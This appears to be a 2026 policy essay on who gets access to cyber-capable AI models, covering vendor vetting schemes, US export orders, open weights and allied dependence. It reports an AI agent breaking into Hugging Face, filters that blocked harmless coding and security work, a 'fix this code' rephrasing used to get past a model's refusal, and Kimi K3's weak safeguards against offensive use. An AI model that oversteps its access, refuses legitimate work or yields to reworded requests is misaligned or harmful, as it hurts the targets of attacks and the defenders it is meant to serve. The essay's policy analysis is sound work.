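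OpenAI based access on the user's identity. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on 5 February, two months before Glasswing, describes a scheme that checked individuals' identities automatically and gave them models that refused less security work. A few organisations got more permissive models. A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI said it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which can look for flaws in a finished program without seeing the source code. That model went only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers at first, so OpenAI's approach was closer to Anthropic's than it appears from the headline numbers.

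In May OpenAI launched Daybreak, a set of security products built around its models and its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two levels of access it added in August. Daybreak Blue removes filters around a general-purpose model, but the model itself still refuses many requests. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work. OpenAI tested both on requests such as chaining exploits together and getting past login checks. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95 per cent of them, while the general model with Blue access completed 2 per cent. Blue is for reading, checking and repairing code, and is almost no use for imitating an attacker.

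Restrictions can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, the staff responding could not use frontier models, according to Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio. He told Infosecurity Magazine (*OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*) that Daybreak Blue closes this gap. It does so only for organisations that get approval before they need it.

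### Who can apply in December 2026

Anthropic replaced Glasswing's invitations with open applications on 6 October and moved existing members into its top tier. The December text of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) includes Mythos 5.2 in all three tiers, so an independent researcher who passes the checks can now use the company's strongest model. OpenAI keeps its most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, for organisations that pass a further review.

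| Scheme | Who can apply | What approval allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users | High-risk testing of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
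| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals over 18, companies, governments | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some general models, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses only, apart from a few exceptions | Fewer refusals on general models including GPT-6.2 Astra, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with separate approval | The newest model trained for security work |

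An individual applying to Anthropic needs a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration-testing firm that wants Red Team Access must show one credential in its own name, such as a recent credit for a CVE, the right to assign CVE numbers, or a recognised testing accreditation. A smaller firm without such a credential can instead submit a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and a recent sample of work. Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. It sets no target for Specialized Access, which it reviews with the US government.

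OpenAI asks individuals for a paid account, an identity check and a physical security key. Both companies forbid members from passing their access on to customers, but each has a separate route for security firms that want to build the models into what they sell.

### Companies that choose the winners

This last permission is valuable, and the objection to private selection is strongest here. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. At that stage, only open-source maintainers had a published way to apply. Security companies compete on how many flaws they catch, so early access to the best model is a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners of both Glasswing and Daybreak (IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* lists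 Daybreak's partners). Their competitors Netskope and Trend Micro joined Glasswing only in June. Three of Anthropic's launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell its models through their cloud services.

This is uncomfortable even without favouritism, because a private firm answerable to its shareholders was deciding which companies and countries would be safer first, and those it left out could not see its reasons or challenge them. The launch list itself is roughly what anyone would choose to cover the most widely used software quickly. Members also depend on the developer afterwards. By default, Anthropic keeps what they send to Mythos and what it returns for 30 days to watch for misuse, and that may include details of flaws they haven't fixed.

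OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) answers the objection most directly. It says it isn't practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promises clear, objective criteria such as identity checks, applied automatically where possible. Anthropic mainly replies that its selection was a stopgap. When it launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body might take over in the medium term, and it has since opened applications to anyone outside the countries it bars.

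The two companies have nearly reversed their positions on published access rules. OpenAI weighs identity and trust, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion is a matter of judgement and could easily favour big, well-known firms. Anthropic, which began by picking partners privately, now tells testing firms exactly which documents to provide, though it says that having them does not guarantee approval.

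Anthropic has been less consistent about its reasons for refusal. An October version of *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gave several, including the risk that a government could compel access and the greater caution Anthropic applies to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The December version omits them. Daybreak's rules don't bar applicants by nationality or ownership, but OpenAI approves each request, so a Chinese applicant can't infer much from that. A firm that Anthropic turns down may apply again after seven days. Neither company's rules allow an appeal to anyone outside the company.

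Moving the decision to government would not automatically fix this, since the Commerce Department's June order gave affected users no notice or hearing either. In Anthropic's top tier, a European operator that wants to use Mythos for high-risk tests of its own power grid must already satisfy both an American company and the American government. The independent body Anthropic suggested in April would answer the objection better, provided it published its reasons and could overturn a refusal, but as of December Anthropic still makes the decisions itself.

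## The case for wide access, open models and public provision

An independent body that could overturn refusals would make the selection fairer, but someone would still decide who gets access. Some critics object to that and think the capability should be more widely available, though they disagree about how. Some want the strongest closed models on general sale, while others want developers to stay free to publish their models' weights, or trained parameters. A third approach is for a government or charity to pay for the search for vulnerabilities and distribute the fixes.

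### What restriction costs

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, published *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) on 29 June, while the Commerce Department's order was still in force. The paper argues that the head start is short. It cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months, and concludes that an open model with Mythos's abilities will be widely available within a year. This roughly matches Anthropic's own forecast of six to twelve months for rival models. Anthropic wanted chosen defenders to use that time to repair software with the best tool, but the Center thinks companies and officials are wasting too much of it on guarding the tool.

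The Center also worries about who gains power in the process. At its launch, Fable 5 notified users when its filters passed their requests to the weaker model, unless their prompts looked like distillation, which means training another model on the first one's answers. Researchers objected, and two days later Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible in those cases too. The episode was small, but a company that controls access to a model can evidently also give people worse answers without their knowing. The Center sees a similar danger in Washington, where officials can use a safety review or an export order to discipline a company that has annoyed them.

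The argument about money is weaker. The Center says restriction draws resources away from patching, and notes that the administration proposed cutting $700 million from CISA's 2027 budget. Such a cut would hurt, but the Center offers no evidence that spending on restriction led to the proposal. Anthropic also paid for repairs in the same programme that limited access to Mythos. Restriction more plausibly draws away attention, since ministers and executives who spend a month arguing over one company's models have less time for hospitals with old software.

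The Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, as the first model of its kind, but objects to making restriction the standard response. It would rather money went to faster patching and to tools that detect break-ins by watching for unusual behaviour, which can work even when the flaw is unknown.

### "Fix this code"

Two weeks earlier, on 14 June, a group of security professionals led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, had made a narrower case. Their open letter, *On Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios reported more than 40 signatories by that evening in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), among them Joe Levy, who runs the security company Sophos. The number later passed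 100. According to SC Media, the signatories listed other models with similar abilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet, and China's Kimi.

Most of the letter's signatories had not seen the research behind the order. Katie Moussouris, who signed the letter but did not lead it, had seen the research because Anthropic privately asked for her opinion of it. Her company, Luta Security, helps organisations handle vulnerability reports. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives her account of what the researchers did. They asked several Anthropic models for a security review of open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 declined. When the researchers told the models to "fix this code" instead, they got usable output, which they turned by hand, in several steps, into scripts that tested the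 patches.

Moussouris argues that nobody can remove this ability without making a model worse at repairs. She is probably right, because a script that tests a patch has to try to trigger the flaw. The government's worry had some basis, since someone could run the same script against an unpatched machine as a first step in an attack. But preventing this would mean stopping nearly every capable coding model from fixing bugs. AI Village, which helped to draft the letter and has organised public attempts to break AI models at the hacker conference DEF CON, adds in *On Fable and Export Controls* that no developer can make a model's safeguards perfect. It also notes that many of the open-source developers who lost Fable were not Americans.

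Moussouris had dealt with a similar mistake. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms and dual-use exports, added controls on "intrusion software" worded so broadly that they covered reporting flaws and responding to attacks. She served on the American expert group that spent years winning exemptions for defenders.

After the order was lifted, Anthropic brought Fable back with stricter filters and admitted that they flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. In July, Moussouris complained in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that most of the affected organisations would never qualify for Mythos. Blocked requests fell sharply when Fable 5.2 arrived in November, which suggests she was right about the filters. Anthropic has partly addressed her complaint about access by opening applications.

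### The letters of July

The June signatories wanted a closed American product back, but a month later the debate was about models that no government can switch off. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and it beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tests, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. After reports that the administration might ban Chinese models, a White House official denied that anyone had seriously discussed a blanket ban. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science chief, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable and training K3 on Nvidia servers that American law bars it from having.

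On 22 July the newly formed Little Tech Association wrote to Trump, Lutnick and Kratsios on behalf of nearly 200 startups. Signatories included the startup investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton. The startups build on Chinese model weights because these are capable and cheap. One founder, Suhail Doshi, predicted that a ban would kill hundreds of companies at once and send their money to Anthropic. The association's director, Harry Godfrey, asked for "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer". Their argument was mainly about business costs, with security as a constraint.

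Bigger companies made the security argument two days later in a joint statement, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared on X. Lichtenberg (2026) reported 25 signatories, including Microsoft and Palantir. The National CIO Review's *25 Tech Companies Urge U.S. Policymakers Not to Restrict Open-Weight AI Models* noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among them, though OpenAI soon joined. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies by 2 August, and the list published with Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) also includes Google, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic has not signed, but eight of the eleven organisations that launched Project Glasswing with it have, so privileged access to a closed model did not stop them from supporting open ones.

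The signatories' main security argument is that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Thieves can steal a closed model, criminals can misuse it, and it can go wrong in ways outsiders cannot detect. If everyone uses the same few models, one failure affects everyone at once. The events of June fit this argument well, since one order to one company removed two models worldwide. An organisation running downloaded weights on its own servers would have kept working.

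That example is good evidence that open weights protect people from losing access, but little evidence for the signatories' larger claim that open models are safer. They compare open models with open-source software, whose code anybody can read and repair. But a model's weights are an enormous list of numbers, and nobody can find dangerous behaviour by reading through them. Outsiders can test an open model more freely than a closed one, which is useful but falls well short of reading it. A popular open model could also become a single point of failure, because thousands of products built on the same weights would share the same weaknesses, and the developer could not correct them all.

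Companies on both sides of the dispute have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers. OpenAI signed but keeps its own security models for approved customers. On the other side, the Next Web article claims that Anthropic and OpenAI pushed hardest for curbs on Chinese models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei denies that his company ever asked for a ban on open weights, and OpenAI's signature is also hard to reconcile with the claim.

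The White House's August framework relies on voluntary cooperation with developers and, at least for now, does not cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The framework leaves the question of Chinese open models for later.

### Paying for the search

A small hospital gains little from being allowed to download Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, because the hospital has no machines that could run the model and few staff who could act on the results. People who think of vulnerability detection as public infrastructure would therefore have a government or foundation pay for the search and give everyone the repaired code. This approach applies Ding and Dafoe's infrastructure logic.

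The best-documented attempt is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025 with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, puts the prize money at $30.5 million. The organisers planted flaws in copies of real open-source programs, and each team built a system that had to find and patch them without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that in the August 2025 final, the seven finalists together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), at an average cost of about $152 per task. In the semi-final a year earlier, teams had found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent.

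The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, by DARPA's count. According to Woeste, the security firm Ada Logics later reproduced 27 real issues, but some were not security problems by the projects' own standards. OSS-Fuzz, a free scanning service, had already found one of the issues, but the project had not yet fixed it.

All seven teams in the competition agreed to publish their systems, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found that hardly anyone outside the original teams could use them, because each system depended on competition cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. Chin's group built a framework that runs on a user's own machines, moved the winning system onto it and found ten unknown bugs, three of them high-severity. The prize money had paid people to write the tools, but making them usable by others took further work.

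DARPA got more from paying for results in live software. It set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who found and fixed flaws in important programs, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 they had found 83 in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux. DARPA paid out $830,000, or $10,000 a flaw. One finalist, FuzzingBrain, has since found 62 flaws in 26 open-source projects, and Woeste reports that maintainers have patched 36 of them. That is a far higher share than in the first weeks of Mythos, when 75 of about 530 reported flaws were patched, though FuzzingBrain's maintainers had many fewer reports and probably more time.

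These sums are small. The challenge's total prize money was less than a twentieth of the cut the administration proposed for CISA. Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse, is also public provision, but it mainly sorts and coordinates reports of flaws, so maintainers who can't afford fixes still need funding from elsewhere.

More money would not solve everything, because the organisations that most need help have been slow to accept it. Theori, the firm that came third, has signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Its researcher Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that some operators did not understand how the systems would work for them, others thought their own staff were enough, and others could not get permission. The delay matters because organisations such as hospitals and water plants have only months to prepare, according to a 27 August open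 letter from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies, reported in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

Operators may also need help testing and installing fixes. Many struggle to test patches on their customised equipment, and some may be unable to patch it at all. Andrew Carney, who managed the challenge for DARPA, says his conversations with operators are mostly about the systems' ability to check that a fix works. The biggest success so far involves equipment makers as well as users. Trail of Bits, the runner-up, works with the US health department, healthcare providers and their suppliers to find and fix flaws in medical devices. A programme for small water companies might do more good by testing and installing fixes than by finding more flaws.

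Public provision can also depend on private models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for the final so that teams could use their language models. The teams' code is open, but anyone who runs it with a rented model relies on the company that provides the model. An open-weight model would end that reliance, but publishing capable weights might help attackers more than defenders.

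### Safeguards that anyone can remove

A closed model's filters run on the developer's computers, but someone who downloads an open model's weights can run the model without such filters. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. An attacker may not need to retrain Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski report that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations when British and American government evaluators tested it.

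Publishing a model's weights also ends the developer's ability to monitor how people use the model. Anthropic caught the Chinese espionage group in 2025 while it was using Anthropic's own service. Had the group run downloaded weights on its own servers, no AI company would have been able to notice.

Amodei replied to the July signatories on Anthropic's behalf three days after their statement. He agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but thought it "at least as likely" that wide access to dangerous capabilities would help attackers more than defenders. His example was biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a vaccine takes years. The imbalance is smaller in software, because a maker can send a fix to millions of machines in a day. But organisations take weeks to install fixes, and some devices never get any, so attackers have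 an advantage there too.

Supporters of open models reply that attackers will have these abilities anyway. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that restrictions would stop American testers from using Chinese models while everyone else still could. The Next Web pointed out that Anthropic made a similar argument in June, when it protested that the ability behind the export order was widely available from other companies. Closed models are not safe either, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the models involved in July's break-in at Hugging Face were closed models that OpenAI was testing.

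These are good reasons not to ban models already in circulation, and Amodei also opposes a ban, since criminals would ignore it. They are weaker reasons for publishing the next, stronger model. A major spy agency may build or steal such a model even if nobody publishes one, but a criminal gang may have to wait for a release. Even an imperfect filter slows the gang down and gives the developer a chance to close its account.

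Mistakes are also harder to undo with open models. The Commerce Department lifted its June order after eighteen days, but nobody can recall published weights. The July signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That rule is sensible for a product that its maker can withdraw, but an open model's harms would be demonstrated only after people already had copies.

Paying for repairs avoids much of this difficulty, because a maintainer who receives a tested patch does not need the model. But attackers can still work out the flaw from the patch, so people who install it late remain at risk.

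Amodei's answer is mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He also mentions early research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable modules, which might make open weights safer to publish. Testing would catch a dangerous open model before release only if its developer were required to take part, and Moonshot is outside American jurisdiction. Amodei acknowledges that the Chinese government would have to participate, and thinks it might cooperate against biological weapons because they threaten China too. An agreement on hacking ability would be harder, since the American and Chinese governments use hacking to spy on each other.

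## The position of countries that do not build the leading models

Washington and Beijing could in principle agree to test dangerous models because their companies build them, while other governments are customers. Woodward and Rogoyski, both at the University of Surrey, call the United States and China producer states and everyone else, to varying degrees, dependent states. Even Britain is dependent by this measure, because the American company Alphabet owns London-based DeepMind. In August 2026 Woodward and Rogoyski argued that dependent states have a new kind of defence problem. The best models are becoming part of how a country protects its hospitals, power grid and ministries, and a foreign government has shown that it can withdraw them within days.

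### Why access matters for defence

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that, over eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it, for about £65 an attempt. A shortage of skilled people used to limit how many such attacks anyone could mount, and Woodward and Rogoyski think that limit is disappearing. Defenders can respond with the same tools, but only if they can obtain, afford and run them. Researchers use the term "trailing-edge organisations" for underfunded bodies with old software that face better-equipped attackers and can't adopt AI defences. A whole country can end up in the same position if another state's export decision cuts its defenders off from these tools.

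If a country lost access to the leading models, its attackers would probably keep their tools, either by running open-weight models without safeguards or by renting closed ones through ordinary commercial accounts, as the Chinese espionage group did in 2025. The country could therefore lose the best defensive tools while still facing attacks from nearly the best offensive ones. This is the most persuasive step in the argument, because the June order cut off government users in allied countries who had done nothing wrong.

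The urgency is less clear. The campaigns seen so far relied on basic security lapses, and Woodward and Rogoyski call the exposure "prospective rather than immediate". They accept that much defensive work, such as sorting through logs, ranking patches and reviewing code, doesn't need the strongest model. They name no break-in that resulted from the June cut-off. The harm they describe was commercial, since businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task.

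Customers who want to switch suppliers have few alternatives. The two producer states hold about 90 per cent of frontier computing power. They are also home to the makers of all fifty top-ranked foundation models, according to an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

### Chokepoints and satellites

Woodward and Rogoyski explain what a producer state can do with this position using an idea that the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called "weaponized interdependence" in 2019. Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and the state with legal power over a hub can use it against others in two ways. It can cut an adversary off (the "chokepoint effect") or watch the traffic passing through (the "panopticon effect"). Farrell and Newman's examples were financial messaging and internet infrastructure. In AI, the hub is a handful of products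 and the cloud services that run them. The June order used the chokepoint effect. Even customers who had bought the models through the big cloud platforms lost access, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic regardless of the reseller.

The panopticon effect gets less attention but may matter just as much when AI is used to find vulnerabilities. A ministry that scans its own software with a rented model sends its code to a foreign company's computers and gets the list of vulnerabilities back from them. The company may also keep copies for a while, as Anthropic does. Woodward and Rogoyski list foreign visibility into sensitive data among the risks that a dependent state should try to remove, but they give no example of Washington exploiting such access.

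Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, argues that the US administration was not weaponising access in June. He thinks it reacted hastily to a reported jailbreak with the only tool it had, and that a White House wanting to coerce its allies would choose something less harmful to America's most profitable companies. He is probably right about the motive, but foreign users still lost access to the models. A better example of access as leverage is the United Arab Emirates, which accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in exchange for its AI partnership with the United States.

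Satellite navigation is a precedent for how dependent states respond. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis, and that was enough to make others build their own systems. Europe's Galileo, Russia's revived GLONASS and China's BeiDou together cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that even friendly states duplicate a capability that one state controls, because no assurance is fully credible. They think assurances about AI are even harder to believe, because the models belong to private firms that also owe duties to shareholders and creditors.

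The comparison with Galileo explains well why allies want an alternative to the leading models, but it gives less reason to think they can have one. Galileo does a fixed job, so once it worked, Europe had a lasting substitute for GPS. A frontier model falls behind within months, and the cost of training the next one has been rising by a factor of two to three and a half each year.

### Reactions after June

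According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the French president said publicly after the June order that Europe's governments could not rely on models that someone else might turn off overnight. Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités* quotes a more careful point made that month by Vincent Strubel, head of ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency. France certifies cloud services partly to protect against a foreign "kill switch", but he said that no certificate guarantees access to a technology whose export another government blocks. He wanted national or European alternatives but said a drive for self-sufficiency would make no sense.

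Diplomacy produced little. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported that leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, discussed a scheme for "trusted partners" in June. Later that month the EU joined Pax Silica, an American initiative for a Western AI supply chain. According to Reiners, France dropped its objections after receiving informal guarantees that members need not copy American export controls on chips, for example on the chipmaking machines of the Dutch company ASML. The EU's most senior digital official, Roberto Viola, went to Washington to sign and first asked for a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, but he returned without one.

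The Commerce Department lifted the June order and Anthropic opened applications for its strongest model in October, so Reiners's claim that American controls on frontier models have only tightened since the G7 discussion is too strong. But no allied government has a binding promise that there won't be another order like June's.

NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July with the question of allied access to leading AI models still unsettled. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported before the summit that European allies were frustrated at waiting for models that only a few countries, including Britain, had been allowed to evaluate, and that the official agenda would barely mention the issue. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, told Politico that allies could have every capability available to their adversaries if they moved first.

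On the day the summit opened, the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) set out the EU's response. The Commission accepts that limiting access may be justified on safety grounds, but objects to companies and foreign governments using opaque criteria to decide who gets it. It says that, without its own computing power and models, Europe will remain a "vulnerable user" of systems that others can suddenly switch off.

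Arthur Mensch, co-founder of the French AI developer Mistral, went further in a Le Monde column, which ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies* summarises. He thinks Europe would be making a fundamental mistake if it followed the "serious people" who want it to let America and China pay for frontier models and then build applications on top, as it did with the internet. Nobody owned the internet's protocols, he argues, whereas the owner of a closed model can raise its price, retire it or cut off access without notice. He expects Europe would get only "second tier export versions" under this arrangement. Mistral would gain a great deal from the spending he recommends, but his distinction between a protocol and a product is correct, and his forecast about export versions is plausible.

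Australian officials have objected to depending on AI models hosted overseas, even though Australia belongs to the United States' closest intelligence alliance. Abigail Bradshaw, who runs the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, told a parliamentary inquiry that her agency already had the most advanced models available, but that access was "entirely reliant on digital connection with the United States". ACS's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* reports that she wants companies to host models in Australia. Chris Crozier, the defence department's AI chief, said the department could not work with technology based offshore, "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off".

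Hosting models in Australia would solve Bradshaw's problem better than Crozier's. A model on Australian servers would keep working if an undersea cable failed, and sensitive data could stay in the country. But the June order covered transfers to any foreign person anywhere, so an American company running its own model in Canberra would still have had to switch it off. Australia would avoid such a shutdown only if it held the model's weights and could legally keep using them.

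Lori Trahan, the Democratic congresswoman who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, said after the November elections that the administration had been wrong to withhold Mythos from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. She wants those allies to get priority access, according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. Washington could easily agree to this because these governments already share secrets with it. Estonia and Poland, which are nearer to Russia, would still have lower priority.

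### What allies have received since

Allied access has improved considerably since the summer. OpenAI says it now provides its cybersecurity models to NATO's communications and information agency, which has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, and to national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine's digital ministry uses OpenAI's Daybreak to look for flaws in civilian infrastructure and test fixes. Clubic reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got OpenAI's models in July after months of requests. By 10 September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). It did not yet have the newest version, roughly as Mensch had predicted.

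The agencies have used the models productively. ENISA used them to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and the software's makers have fixed all four. The worst, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, was in Vulnerability-Lookup, an open-source program for tracking vulnerabilities. When a user asked to recover an account, the program sent a link but never checked whether anyone had already used it. An attacker with an old link could reset the password and take over the account.

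In November ENISA and CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU's own institutions, described a larger review of 27 software projects using several frontier models. Maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95 per cent of those as genuine. That is a very good rate by the standards of volunteers who are used to sifting through false reports, but it excludes the findings they had not assessed. OpenAI, which quotes the figure, sells one of the tools.

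Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in RouterOS, the software on MikroTik's routers. Its researchers directed the search and tested each suspected flaw on real equipment. They then worked with MikroTik on disclosure and confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks they had seen. The result is useful to everyone who runs those routers, including people in countries with no access to any restricted model.

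Each agency still needs an American company's permission and the American government's tolerance. Access also depends on a country's diplomatic influence. Costa Rica declared a national emergency after a ransomware attack in 2022, but it has neither NATO membership nor a company like ASML to bargain with.

### What each remedy would cost

Governments have four main ways to reduce the risk, and their costs vary enormously. The figures below come from Woodward and Rogoyski, except for the European Commission's estimate for sovereign frontier AI.

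| Remedy | Rough cost | Risk it reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access by treaty or contract | Little money, but possibly political concessions | Sudden withdrawal without warning or consultation | The producer state can break its promise |
| Hosting open-weight models at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Losing everything when a foreign model goes | Weaker cyber ability, and doubt about future releases |
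| Pooled regional capability | Varies; the EU hopes to mobilise €200 billion | Being too small to afford machines and specialists | Imported chips and slow joint decisions |
| Training a frontier model | $1–3 billion per model by late 2027, on a cluster costing $3–5 billion; hundreds of billions of euros for a lasting EU capacity | Dependence on foreign developers | Imported chips, and the same bill again for the next model |

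A guarantee is the only cheap way for a country to keep its access to the strongest models. Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to seek the kind of assurances they seek for energy and defence supplies, including published criteria for any restriction, prior consultation, exceptions for allies and some remedy afterwards. They suggest bargaining with goods that the states producing the models need, such as ASML's machines or Taiwan's chips. Their own GPS example led them to say that such assurances are never fully credible, and it is the best argument against relying on them. A promise can still be worth having if it makes officials consult allies before they act, because the lack of warning caused much of the damage in June.

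Private contracts can add notice periods, but a company can't honour one when its government orders an immediate stop. The European Commission's planned "blueprint", due by the end of 2026, is meant to tell developers which European organisations should qualify for restricted models and what the EU will do if someone withdraws access. It has a similar limit because it will be guidance, with no new obligations for developers or the US Commerce Department. The Commission is also considering buying access jointly on behalf of member states, which would give it more bargaining power.

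A country that hosts an open-weight model has a fallback that no foreign official can take away. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that important organisations use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer states, keep an open model in reserve, and regularly test switching to it. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 similarly directs American national security agencies to use diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

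A country that wants Kimi K3 as a fallback needs the hardware to run it as well as the weights, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors. Renting K3 from a hosting company doesn't solve this, because that service could also be cut off. K3 is also weaker at cyber work than the strongest closed models. British and American government testers found that it completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while those models succeeded in six or seven. A defender who switched to K3 in an emergency would keep most routine work going but would miss vulnerabilities that a well-equipped attacker might find.

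European officials are seriously considering Chinese models. EU agencies have been evaluating them on secure infrastructure, according to *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026). Reiners notes that the timing is awkward because Europe had only recently accepted the American view that Chinese technology is a security risk.

China might also restrict the supply of its models. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *China may be closing the AI gates* (July 2026) relayed a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, including open-weight ones. One reason was a fear that someone would use Mythos against Chinese interests. Moonshot released K3 soon afterwards, so Beijing had not cut off access, and the rules under discussion might apply only to future models. But Chinese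 developers supply nearly all of the world's current open-weight language models. If China stopped releasing them, a country could keep the copy it had but would be relying on an ageing model, much as it would if Washington withdrew a closed one. The American government could also restrict which Chinese models its own firms and allies may use, and then access to both American and Chinese models would depend on Washington.

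Pooling resources suits countries that can't afford the machines or the staff alone. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 processors each, while a single American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2, already has about 550,000. Europe would still import the processors, and its industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much as America's. National projects elsewhere also depend on other countries. About 70 per cent of those in the Center for a New American Security's index involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of these partners are American. A government that builds its own data centre to escape American cloud companies may therefore end up relying on American hardware instead.

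The cost of real independence is harder to estimate. ITPro reports that the EU's upper estimate for sovereign AI is €18 billion, while research commissioned by the trade body CCIA Europe put the cost at €115 billion over ten years. CCIA Europe's members are mostly American companies that would lose business. The Commission's figure of "hundreds of billions" is higher, presumably because it includes building frontier models as well as moving existing services to European suppliers. For comparison, the EU's main research programmes are putting about €200 million into AI for cybersecurity by the end of the current budget.

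Better algorithms halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, so a determined state can always build a model that matches the previous year's best. Such a model would help with much code review, but it wouldn't give the state the head start that Anthropic's early partners got, because attackers would have the same ability by then. Woodward and Rogoyski think that frontier training is out of reach for most countries, and that attempting it would take money from cheaper work that protects people sooner. Britain's choices support this view. Its flagship AI supercomputer in Bristol draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster needs some 25 to 35 times as much. The government is buying computing power, expertise in testing and an open-weight national model, and leaving diplomats to deal with its remaining exposure.

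### Having people who can use the tools

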